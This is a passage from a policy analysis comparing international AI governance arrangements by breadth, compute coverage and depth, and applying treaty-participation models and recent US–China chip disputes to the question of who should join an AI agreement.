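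WAICO's scores are the least certain because they describe a proposal. They are based on a founding statement, which is usually broader and vaguer than the negotiated legal texts available for several other cases. WAICO has had a treaty and a list of signatories since governments signed an agreement in July, so its score for formal machinery would probably now rise from 1 to at least 2.

In the study, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would come mostly from developing countries, and most of the founding members do. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, one of the Western-led bodies. Comparing the founders with the institutes' network turns up one shared member, Kenya, which is on the list of founders in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Supercar Blondie is a site known for sports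 cars, but its totals of ten African and twelve Asian countries match AsiaOne's.

### Counting the states that take part

WAICO's breadth score of 1.00 means that any state may join. Dividing the number of participating states by the UN's 193 members gives its actual breadth. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the 29 states that signed in July as founding members, which gives a figure of 0.15 (29 ÷ 193). China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by November, which raises the figure to 0.20.

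Signing does not yet bind a state, however. China has ratified the agreement and Russia has accepted it. If they are the only two so far, the share of states bound by it is 0.01. WAICO's breadth is therefore 1.00, 0.20 or 0.01, depending on whether one counts the states that may join the agreement, have signed it or are bound by it.

The study's score of 0.30 for the Hiroshima Process happens to be close to the share that one possible count gives. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, puts the Friends Group at "66 countries and region" in March 2026, and 66 ÷ 193 is 0.34. The total seems to include a region that is not a state, because the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) counted 57 countries and one region the previous October. Excluding the region gives 65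 ÷ 193, which still rounds to 0.34.

So WAICO is more than three times as broad as the Hiroshima Process by rule, but the Hiroshima Process has more participants. The two counts measure different commitments. A Friend supports the spirit of a voluntary code that seven other governments wrote, whereas Malaysia, if it ratifies the WAICO agreement, will belong to an organisation with treaty obligations and presumably have some part in its decisions. The Hiroshima Process's closest equivalent to a WAICO member is a G7 government, and the seven G7 governments give a breadth of 0.04.

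The UN bodies come closest to matching their score of 1.00, since 84% of UN members sent delegations to the first Global Dialogue, though attendance is also a light commitment.

The breadth of the institutes' network depends on how we count the EU, which is one of its ten members. The other nine are states, which gives a breadth of 0.05. Counting all 27 EU countries brings the total to 35 states and the breadth to 0.18. But some of those countries, such as Slovenia, have no seat of their own. An EU body attends on Slovenia's behalf, and Slovenia may never have sent anyone to a meeting. The lower figure is therefore a better measure of how many states do the work. The higher one is a better measure of how far the network's methods might spread if the EU wrote them into its rules.

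### Counting computing power

Coverage is harder to measure than breadth because no one has a full list of frontier AI capability by country. Computing power is the best-documented part of that capability. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, uses customs records and data on domestic chip production to estimate where AI chips have gone. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) puts the share for all other countries combined at 18 per cent, in figures that run to June 2026.

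China's share of AI hardware depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. It received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips over the same period but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data. The shares differ because many of the chips in China are slower than those American companies buy.

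By these shares, an agreement between the United States and China would cover 72 + 10 = 82 per cent. The coverage of the other arrangements must be estimated, because separate figures for most countries are hard to find. A Hindi explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India's share at 1.6 per cent. India does not belong to the G7, the institutes' network or WAICO, so its share can be left out of their coverage. That leaves about 16 per cent for all countries other than the United States, China and India.

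The G7 has at least 72 per cent of the computing power, because the United States alone has that much. Its share would be 88 per cent if the other six members had all of the remaining 16 per cent, but some of that is in places such as Malaysia, so the true figure is lower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan as playing "marginal roles" in AI supercomputers, which also suggests that the G7's share is closer to 72 per cent than to 88.

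The institutes' network has the same limits. Its coverage is at least as high as the G7's, because it includes five G7 countries directly and Germany and Italy through the EU. Australia, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the rest of the EU raise its coverage, but the total stays within the same 16 per cent.

China gives WAICO a share of at least 10 per cent. That share would reach 26 per cent if WAICO's other signatories held everything outside the United States, China and India, but the actual figure must be lower because Japan and the EU hold some of that remainder.

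WAICO has 38 states to the US–China pair's two, or 0.20 of all states against 0.01, but even its highest possible coverage of computing power is less than a third of the pair's. The G7's coverage is closer to the pair's, and would exceed it only if the six members other than the United States together had more computing power than China.

Adding members affects breadth and coverage very differently. If every UN member except the United States joined WAICO, its breadth would be 0.99 and its coverage about 28 per cent. If the United States alone joined the present 38 members, breadth would barely change, but coverage would rise to at least 82 per cent. At present, coverage mostly depends on whether the United States is a member, so it is a poor guide to what an arrangement lacks. The G7 and the US–China pair have similar coverage, for example, but only the pair includes the developers in Hangzhou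 and Beijing.

Coverage can also change when no state joins or leaves. Banyan Hill puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. If the trend continues, any group that includes the United States will gain coverage without adding members. China may find it hard to reverse this with its own chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

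#### Location, ownership and use

Epoch's shares are based on where chips are located, but foreigners may own the chips in a country, or customers abroad may use them. An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia counts towards WAICO by location, because Malaysia has signed the agreement, but towards the United States by ownership. WAICO could do little with that data centre if Washington objected.

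China's share is lower when computing power is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned about 71 per cent.

Counting by user rather than location raises China's share, because Chinese developers rent chips in other countries. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, which covers Chinese technology, estimates that about a fifth of China's computing supply in November 2026 came from remote access. If the other four-fifths is the 10 per cent of the world's total located in China, Chinese users have about 12.5 per cent (10 ÷ 0.8). This figure is rough because it combines two separate models. The new American rule on remote access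 could reduce that share, because suppliers now need a licence for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of chips.

An older measure gives an even higher figure. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data for China as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

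Smuggling makes every figure for China's computing power less certain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Customs records show some of the problem, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

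On these estimates, China's share is therefore between about 5 and 15 per cent, and perhaps higher. This uncertainty is large for judging China's progress, but it does not affect the comparison above. At any of these values, the US–China pair covers most of the world's AI computing power and WAICO covers a small part.

Computing power is also only one ingredient of capability. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have built competitive models with fewer resources than their American rivals, and The Korea Times reports that a new model from the French company Mistral outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. China and France would probably have a larger share of frontier AI if one could count good models instead of chips. But the United States and China together have a similar share of other ingredients, such as researchers, as they do of computing power. The TIME essay that Newsroom America summarises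 cites a Carnegie study of more than 10,000 researchers who published at NeurIPS in 2025, three-quarters of whom worked for employers in the United States or China.

The best measure also depends on what an agreement would do. For a rule on the largest training runs, national totals of computing capacity include too much, because they count thousands of small clusters that could not host such a run. A planner would want to know who has the very large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For a rule on what companies sell to hospitals, the number of users would matter more than either measure of capacity.

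### Putting depth beside breadth and coverage

The five-point score for formal machinery is an unreliable measure of depth. An organisation with a charter, staff, a budget, voting rules and a list of members would score 5 even if it only held conferences. The US–China dialogue would score at most 1, for having a defined membership. If the two presidents made and kept a one-page agreement to halt a particular kind of training, it would greatly affect developers without changing the score.

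Depth means a change in what members do, so measuring it requires comparing their conduct with what they would have done anyway. CAIDP counts 25 organisations with published Hiroshima reports. If 20 of them would have released the same information without being asked, the process changed the conduct of only five, and a count of reports would overstate its depth by a factor of five. The real number is unknown, though some companies' entries in the Friends Group's plan describe things they were already doing.

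Without such comparisons, a number for depth would be more precise than the evidence allows. It is safer to describe what members of each arrangement are expected to do, as the table does for the end of 2026. The breadth figures count states with their own seat, or signatories in WAICO's case. The coverage figures are based on where chips acquired between 2022 and June 2026 are located.

| Arrangement | Entry rule | Breadth | Coverage | Depth |
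|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 (Hiroshima Process) | Shared values | 0.04 | 72–88% | Voluntary code, with public reports by some companies |
| Institutes' network | Shared values | 0.05 | 72–88% | Voluntary guidance and joint tests |
| WAICO | Statehood | 0.20 | 10–26% | Treaty on cooperation, with no known limits on developers |
| United States and China | Closed to other states | 0.01 | 82% | Exchange of views, and an incident channel not known to be open |

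## What is gained and lost by admitting more states

A state that joins an agreement on AI places its laboratories, data centres and exporters under the agreement's rules, but it also brings its own objections to the negotiation. A state may also gain more by staying out of the agreement if others are already doing the work it requires. Economists and political scientists studied these problems in environmental, trade and arms treaties long before anyone proposed one on AI.

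### Why a fourth state stays out

No world authority can make a state sign a treaty or keep to one. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members do better by staying than by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two models that such treaties achieve little more than no cooperation would when many countries share a resource.

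Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, later described the problem with a model simple enough to solve by hand. In this model, all states are identical, and signatories keep their promises. States first decide whether to sign an agreement. The signatories then choose together whether to take a costly precaution, and every other state chooses for itself.

In a simple example, each of ten states can take a precaution, such as holding back new AI models for outside tests. A state that does so lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the payoff of all ten states, itself included, by 0.4 each. If *k* states take the precaution, each of them gets 0.4*k* − 1 and each outsider gets 0.4*k*.

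| States taking the precaution | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | no outsiders |

A state acting alone would give up 1 and get back 0.4, so it does nothing. Two states acting together would each lose 0.2, but three would each gain 0.2, so three is the smallest group for which the precaution is worthwhile.

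The group of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would each lose 0.2 by carrying on, so they would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 0.2, so it has a reason to stay.

A fourth state has no such reason to join. As an outsider it gets 1.2 without contributing anything, and as a member it would get 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6. If it had already joined, it would do better by leaving, because the other three would still gain from continuing to cooperate.

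The same thing happens in larger groups. If all ten states took the precaution, each would get 3, for a total of 30. But any one of them could leave and get 3.6, and others could follow until only three remained. Those three would then get 0.2 each and the other seven 1.2 each, for a total of 9, less than a third of the original 30.

In Barrett's model, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 0.4, the ratio is 2.5, so the group has three members. A larger benefit makes the group smaller. At a benefit of 0.6, only two states sign, although full cooperation would be worth 50 in total. At 0.11, all ten sign because the other nine would stop cooperating if anyone left, but full cooperation is worth only 1 in total. Barrett concludes that states can sustain the least cooperation where they would gain the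 most from it.

A threat of punishment does not solve the problem in a group of ten. Suppose one state skips its precaution for a year and resumes it the next, and the other nine retaliate by withholding theirs for that second year. Each of the nine would get only 0.4, compared with 3 if they forgave the offender at once. They would probably forgive it, and a state that expects forgiveness can cheat. In a group of three, the threat is credible because each punisher would get 0.4 by retaliating and only 0.2 by forgiving.

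*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, is more hopeful about repetition. It suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because states that expect to keep dealing with one another have more reason to cooperate. Barrett's result implies that this will help small groups more than large ones. In his model, two states can always sustain cooperation if both gain from it.

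#### How well the model fits AI

Barrett acknowledges that real states are not identical. In AI, a precaution by the United States or China could do more for everyone than the same precaution by dozens of other states.

A powerful state may also have enough at stake to act alone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" to such states. They have the means and motive to supply a public good whatever the rest of the world does. A public good is something everyone can use without leaving less for others. In the ten-state example, a state that valued its own precaution at 1.5 would take it, at a cost of 1, even if no other state joined.

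Barrett gives a similar explanation for the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every industrial country would have wanted to ban these chemicals even if no other country did. The harder tasks were to attract poorer countries and to keep production from moving to states outside the treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If governments came to believe that the danger made a moratorium in their own interest, free riding would matter less, but a laboratory might still move its work to a country without one.

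*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Barrett's about high stakes. It finds that an AI agreement becomes more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe. Its model has two sides, and when one defects the race restarts, so the defector loses the protection too. In Barrett's larger groups, a state that leaves keeps the protection because the others continue to cooperate. High stakes may therefore keep the United States and China in a bilateral pact but still leave many states outside a broader one.

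### When one state decides the result

In the ten-state example, precautions add up and each counts equally. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) showed that the problem changes when precautions combine in other ways.

For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets. If each family on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, the largest contribution determines the level. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds a good one, the other nine attempts no longer matter.

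Two hypothetical groups each have ten states, whose precautions are rated from 0 to 1. In the uneven group, nine states take strict precautions (0.9) and one takes lax precautions (0.2). In the even group, all ten take moderate precautions (0.4).

| How precautions combine | Uneven group | Even group |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| The lowest one counts | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The highest one counts | 0.9 | 0.4 |

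If protection equals the lowest level of precaution any member takes, the even group is twice as safe, although nine of its members take less than half as much precaution as their counterparts in the uneven group. A strict agreement that one essential state ignores can therefore protect people less than a moderate one that every state follows. Under the other two rules, the uneven group is safer.

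The incentives also differ. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in voluntary effort is smaller for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, and larger for best-shot goods. A family that neglects its stretch of sea wall floods its own house along with everyone else's, but a laboratory can reasonably hope that another will find the vaccine. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) with participants who chose in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

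These findings are less reassuring for rival states than for neighbours on an island. No family on the island gains from a gap in the sea wall, but a government has a private reason to keep its precautions low if it expects a powerful model to give it a military or economic lead.

#### Which AI problems are of which kind

The science of evaluation is close to a best-shot good, meaning that the best single contribution provides most of the benefit. If Britain's institute finds a reliable way to measure how well a model can hack into computers, institutes in Nairobi and Seoul can use the same method. A few well-funded states can therefore supply this science, but each may wait for another to pay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that safety research may be underfunded for this reason and proposes a joint international project with exceptional computing power, engineers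 and access to models.

Containing a dangerous model looks more like a weakest-link good, at least among the states able to build one. Suppose five states could build a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon, and four of them forbid it. People in all five are still at risk if a laboratory in the fifth builds and releases the model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues for international agreements partly on the grounds that AI harms cross borders. A state with no laboratory or data centre capable of building such a model adds little to containment by signing.

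Both classifications are open to dispute. A few states can write a good test, but other states still have to trust and use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes broad membership for the joint project in the long run, so that developers around the world recognise its findings. For example, a British testing method would do little about a dangerous model in Hangzhou if nobody there believed its results.

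States may also be unwilling to share what they learn. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work advances AI capabilities or requires advanced ones. For example, a technique that brings out a model's hidden skill for testing might also help a developer turn that skill into a product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that some people are suspicious of cooperation on AI, even though many experts call for more of it.

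*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic about some subjects. It lists risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods as areas where competitors can all gain by cooperating. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. The comparison is reasonable for a shared way of grading tests, but weaker for governments that may one day use the same technology against each other, because neither aircraft maker has a reason to want the other's planes to be unsafe.

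Containment may not depend entirely on the weakest state, partly because the others may be able to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) identifies two dangers to its proposed coalition, countries that stay outside and members that run secret projects. The coalition would rely on enforcement and on keeping the technology from spreading to deal with open violations. If nine states could deny the tenth the chips it needed, they could contain a model without the tenth state's consent, and their combined strength would matter more than whether it signed. Even if the tenth state joined, it could still run a secret project.

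Nobody knows how many states need to take part, because that depends on how fast the ability to build dangerous models spreads. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and infers that AI capabilities spread quickly. But this evidence concerns the two leading countries and does not show that a country with few advanced chips could catch up as fast.

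### The lowest common denominator

Suppose nine states would accept a sixty-day delay for testing each new model, and a tenth would accept only ten days. If all ten must agree to one text, the delay will be ten days at most. Critics of universal talks expect this to happen repeatedly, producing agreements that contain only what the most reluctant government can accept.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, applies the criticism to AI. It warns that UN talks on AI could sink to the lowest common denominator because the UN usually works by consensus. It notes that critics have already made this complaint about the UN's Summit of the Future and Global Digital Compact. It still credits such talks with signalling that states are willing to cooperate.

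The record on AI is consistent with the complaint. The summit declarations that both the United States and China signed require little of either country, and the UN's Global Dialogue ended in a summary that governments did not have to sign. Even supporters of universal coordination describe the common ground in very general terms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the "People-Centered and AI for Good" approach as the broad foundation for global consensus, but a developer could endorse that phrase without delaying any releases.

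#### Whether breadth is the cause

These texts may be weak because of rivalry between states rather than the number of states involved. Abiri blames the race between the United States and China, which he says reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". Governments that believe every safeguard helps a rival will resist strict rules however many states take part.

Chatham House's own account of the deadlock also focuses on the two leading powers. The United States sees no reason to constrain its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. Both objections would remain if the other 191 UN members were excluded from negotiations, and direct talks between the two countries have so far produced only modest commitments.

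Admitting the United States or China should therefore reduce an agreement's depth more than admitting most other states would, but those two would also add the most coverage.

Agreements among allies can be shallow too. The Hiroshima code is voluntary, and Pax Silica is not binding. Chatham House describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as non-binding and highly contested, although most major AI companies have agreed to follow it. France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, won weaker rules on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) in the EU's AI Act. The Act is still binding law and goes further than any UN text on AI. The EU could adopt it because its members already share law-making institutions, which most groups of allies lack.

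Older security treaties also weaken the link between breadth and depth. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared several of them:

- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states. It can send inspectors to any of them, and it oversees the destruction of their stockpiles.
- The Biological Weapons Convention, another treaty with a broad membership, has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while belonging to it, until defectors exposed the programme.
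- The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a smaller group of states coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus. Critics accuse Russia of using that rule to block updates to the control lists.

A treaty with many members can still have strong inspections, and a smaller group can still stall. But chemical weapons may have been easier to give up than frontier AI, because governments do not expect such weapons to make their economies grow.

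Research on larger sets of agreements gives mixed results. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the supposed dilemma too simple because depth has several dimensions. A treaty might, for example, contain precise duties but no way to settle disputes. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that a trade-off exists when a large group of states first negotiates a trade agreement, because their preferences differ so much, but they expect none in follow-up agreements. Their argument implies more difficulty for AI negotiations, which are at an early stage.

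### Different duties for different members

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) traces the trade-off to earlier models' assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. In one of these models, eleven states are ranked by their willingness to cut pollution, and the members vote on a single limit for everyone. If all eleven belong, the majority chooses the limit that the sixth state prefers. If only the five most willing belong, they choose the stricter limit that the third prefers, so admitting the more reluctant states loosens the limit for every member.

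In practice, treaties often don't set the same limit for every member. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, gave its members different greenhouse gas targets. Gilligan shows how the trade-off changes when members can have different targets.

His example has five states that pollute a shared environment. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. Each would like the others to emit nothing. One of the four proposes a treaty whose terms give each state enough to make it sign and comply.

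| | Treaty of four, without the heavy polluter | Treaty of all five |
|---|---|---|
| The state that proposes the treaty | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the three other light polluters | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| The heavy polluter | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 3.465 | 2.182 |

Admitting the reluctant state, a heavy polluter, cuts total pollution by more than a third. It gets a lenient limit, but the other three states cut their own pollution further than they would in the smaller treaty, because the heavy polluter's reduction makes the treaty worth more to them and the proposer can ask more of them in return. Only the proposer pollutes slightly more.

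An AI treaty could assign different duties in the same way. The United States and China might agree to test AI systems before release, while Malaysia might report large shipments of chips to its data centres and Togo might name an official to receive incident warnings. Developers in California would have no reason to demand a shorter test because Togo had a lighter duty. This arrangement would also be consistent with the aims of Blomquist and colleagues, who want broad cooperation without weakening the accountability of the states and companies that lead in AI.

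#### Where the reply runs out

Gilligan's model does not solve the free-rider problem. The heavy polluter would prefer to stay outside the treaty while the other four states cut their pollution. It signs because Gilligan assumes that a treaty needs every invited state, so if one refuses, negotiations resume and pollution stays unchanged. He acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state. If a treaty can take effect that way, Barrett's fourth state can again stay out. Sanctions on outsiders or admission in stages might change its choice.

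Setting separate duties for each state also takes longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, observe that one agreement for all wastes incentives because it offers every state the same terms, however burdensome compliance is for each. Tailored bilateral deals avoid this waste but require much more negotiation. If every pair of the 193 UN members made its own deal, there would be 18,528 deals. A single treaty listing each state's duties would need far less paperwork, though governments would still argue over those duties.

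Some agreements also need one policy for everyone. Gilligan gives the example of Europe's monetary union, whose members share a single money supply and debated whether a "hard core" should go ahead first. A common format for AI test results is similar, because it is useful only if laboratories in different countries all follow it.

Admitting a state on looser terms can also undermine containment. Suppose nine states limit the computing power a developer may use, and a tenth signs only because its limit is ten times higher. If a developer in the tenth state can build a dangerous model within that limit, the other nine have accepted a burden without removing the danger. In Gilligan's example, by contrast, a large cut by one state can make up for a small cut by another.

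The states able to build the most dangerous models may therefore need nearly identical limits, and the most reluctant of them would still make those limits less strict. Other states could join with lighter duties, which would do little to weaken the agreement.

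## Whether coordination among allies sharpens rivalry

Limits on the most dangerous models would do little unless the United States and China both accepted them. An allied group could put such an agreement further out of reach if it left China more suspicious and more determined to catch up. Critics of AI blocs expect this to happen, and their argument has three steps:

1. The excluded power sees the allied group as a threat.
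2. It responds by speeding up its own AI work or by founding a group of its own.
3. The response adds more danger than the allied group's rules remove.

The argument holds only if every step does. China might feel threatened but only issue a statement, or it might found an organisation that runs training courses, which would do little to make AI more dangerous. Even a faster race could be acceptable if the allies' rules prevented enough accidents.

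### Whether an excluded power feels threatened

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how states can frighten one another without meaning to. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. For example, a state might buy tanks because it fears its neighbour. The neighbour cannot be sure that the tanks are only for defence, so it buys some too, and both end up poorer and no safer.

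Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is mildest when defence is easier and states can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, as with fixed fortress guns.

Officials in Beijing can read the institute network's guidance on testing AI models and see that nothing in it could harm China. A frontier model built for defence could also be used for attack, because a system that finds flaws in a country's own software can find them in another country's. If allies pooled their chips to train a model for cyber defence, Beijing would have no easy way to check what else they meant to do with it.

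Export controls fit Jervis's account less well. In a security dilemma, a state harms others as a side effect of protecting itself, but American chip controls are meant to hold back certain Chinese capabilities. Better communication can calm mistaken fears, but it would not resolve this real conflict of interests. Chinese developers would still be short of chips even if American officials explained the policy with complete honesty.

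#### Two Chinese replies in one week

In November 2026, China had to respond to an allied pact and a new American chip rule within two days, which allows a rough comparison of its reactions. On 16 November, the day after ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity. She said "there should be no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", as Tseng reported in The Epoch Times. When asked whether Xi would raise the pact with Trump that week, she said only that the two sides were in communication.

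State media were harsher. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain. But Mao's wording dates from China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed ideological lines and exclusive groups in AI, so her reply is weak evidence that this particular pact alarmed Beijing.

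The chip rule requires suppliers to get a US licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

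National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the licence threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. Chips already in place can also fall under the rule if the operator later rents them to Chinese customers on this scale.

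China responded much more strongly to the rule than to the pact. On 17 November its commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry had answered the pact with a statement of principle, but it now accused the United States of economic coercion and promised "necessary steps", as NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reported.

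The comparison is imperfect because the rule came second and Chinese officials may have been reacting to both measures. Still, the threat came in response to the measure that took computing power away. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the network's testing guidance appears to have drawn a similar threat, which suggests that sharing knowledge within a group provokes China far less than trying to deny it goods.

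The rule was also an American measure, and it burdened some of America's partners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists new licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain companies. It also warns of immediate disruption for some chip designers in Israel. All three countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the Bureau filed the rule. The episode therefore supports the claim that denying chips provokes China, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of coordination among allies. If the signatories began to enforce one another's controls, Beijing would have more reason to treat the pact itself as a threat.

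### How China has responded since 2023

The argument also predicts a sequence in which allied or American moves come first and Chinese countermoves follow. At first sight, the dates fit.

| Date | United States and partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Washington tightens its chip rules (17 October) | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative (18 October) |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan (23 July) | China proposes WAICO (26 July) |
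| December 2025 to January 2026 | Pax Silica begins, then Washington eases some chip licensing | |
| June to July 2026 | The European Union joins Pax Silica | 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai (16 July) |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration (15 November) and chip rule (filed 16 November) | Criticism, a threat of countermeasures and a delay to metal export controls |

The gaps in October 2023 and July 2025 are too short for the earlier event to have caused the later one. Governments do not draft global initiatives overnight, and three days is hardly enough to plan an international organisation. Xi presented the initiative at a summit in Beijing, and China proposed WAICO at an annual conference in Shanghai, so the dates of those meetings explain the timing at least as well as a reaction would.

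China could have been responding to earlier moves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) built on a rule of 7 October 2022 that had already restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A year was long enough to prepare a diplomatic response, and the initiative's complaints about technological barriers suggest that its drafters were thinking of the controls. The American plan of July 2025, which called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies, likewise continued an existing policy.

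Pax Silica cannot have caused the WAICO proposal, because China made it more than four months before the pact began. The pact could have made the later negotiations more urgent. It had 24 signatories by its June 2026 summit, according to Yurieva, and China held its own signing ceremony three weeks later. But China would probably have held the ceremony at its annual conference even without the pact.

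In June 2026 Mao Ning said that the governance initiative and WAICO aimed to "build consensus through dialogue", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). China's explanation does not mention retaliation, but governments rarely admit to founding an organisation out of resentment, so the statement proves little about China's motives.

The United States has not escalated steadily either. Through Pax Silica, it sought to secure its supply chains with partners it expected to share its concerns about China. A month after that effort began, it made some chips easier to sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review.

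#### When states build rival institutions

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane studied how dissatisfied states challenge international bodies. They distinguish between regime shifting, in which states move to another existing forum, and competitive regime creation, in which they found a new one. In either case, the states use one institution to contest the rules or practices of another.

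WAICO looks like competitive regime creation because it is a new institution whose founder objects to Western-led groups, but its published functions do not obviously conflict with the Hiroshima code or the institutes' testing guidance. At the moment, it mostly offers services that the Western-led groups do not. The term would fit well if WAICO wrote a safety test that contradicted the network's methods and its members rejected the network's results.

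A state may help found a rival body even when it belongs to the existing one. Germany was a member of the International Energy Agency but led the campaign for a separate renewable energy agency, founded in 2009, because it wanted more attention to wind and solar power. China might likewise have wanted its own AI organisation even with a seat in the institutes' network, since membership would not have let it host the headquarters or write the first draft of the rules.

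#### Whether exclusion speeds China up

China could also respond by working faster, and there is some evidence of this in chipmaking. A Chinese-language commentary in Science and Technology Daily cites a June 2026 Associated Press investigation, which found that American export controls were helping Chinese chip companies grow and weakening Nvidia's position in China. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in presenting the controls as a failure.

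*The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column by an American with different sympathies, describes a similar mechanism. It argues that letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad had drawn business away from China's own chip factories. Closing that option should send some of that business back. The column also cites a Reuters report that tighter controls were slowing Chinese AI progress within weeks.

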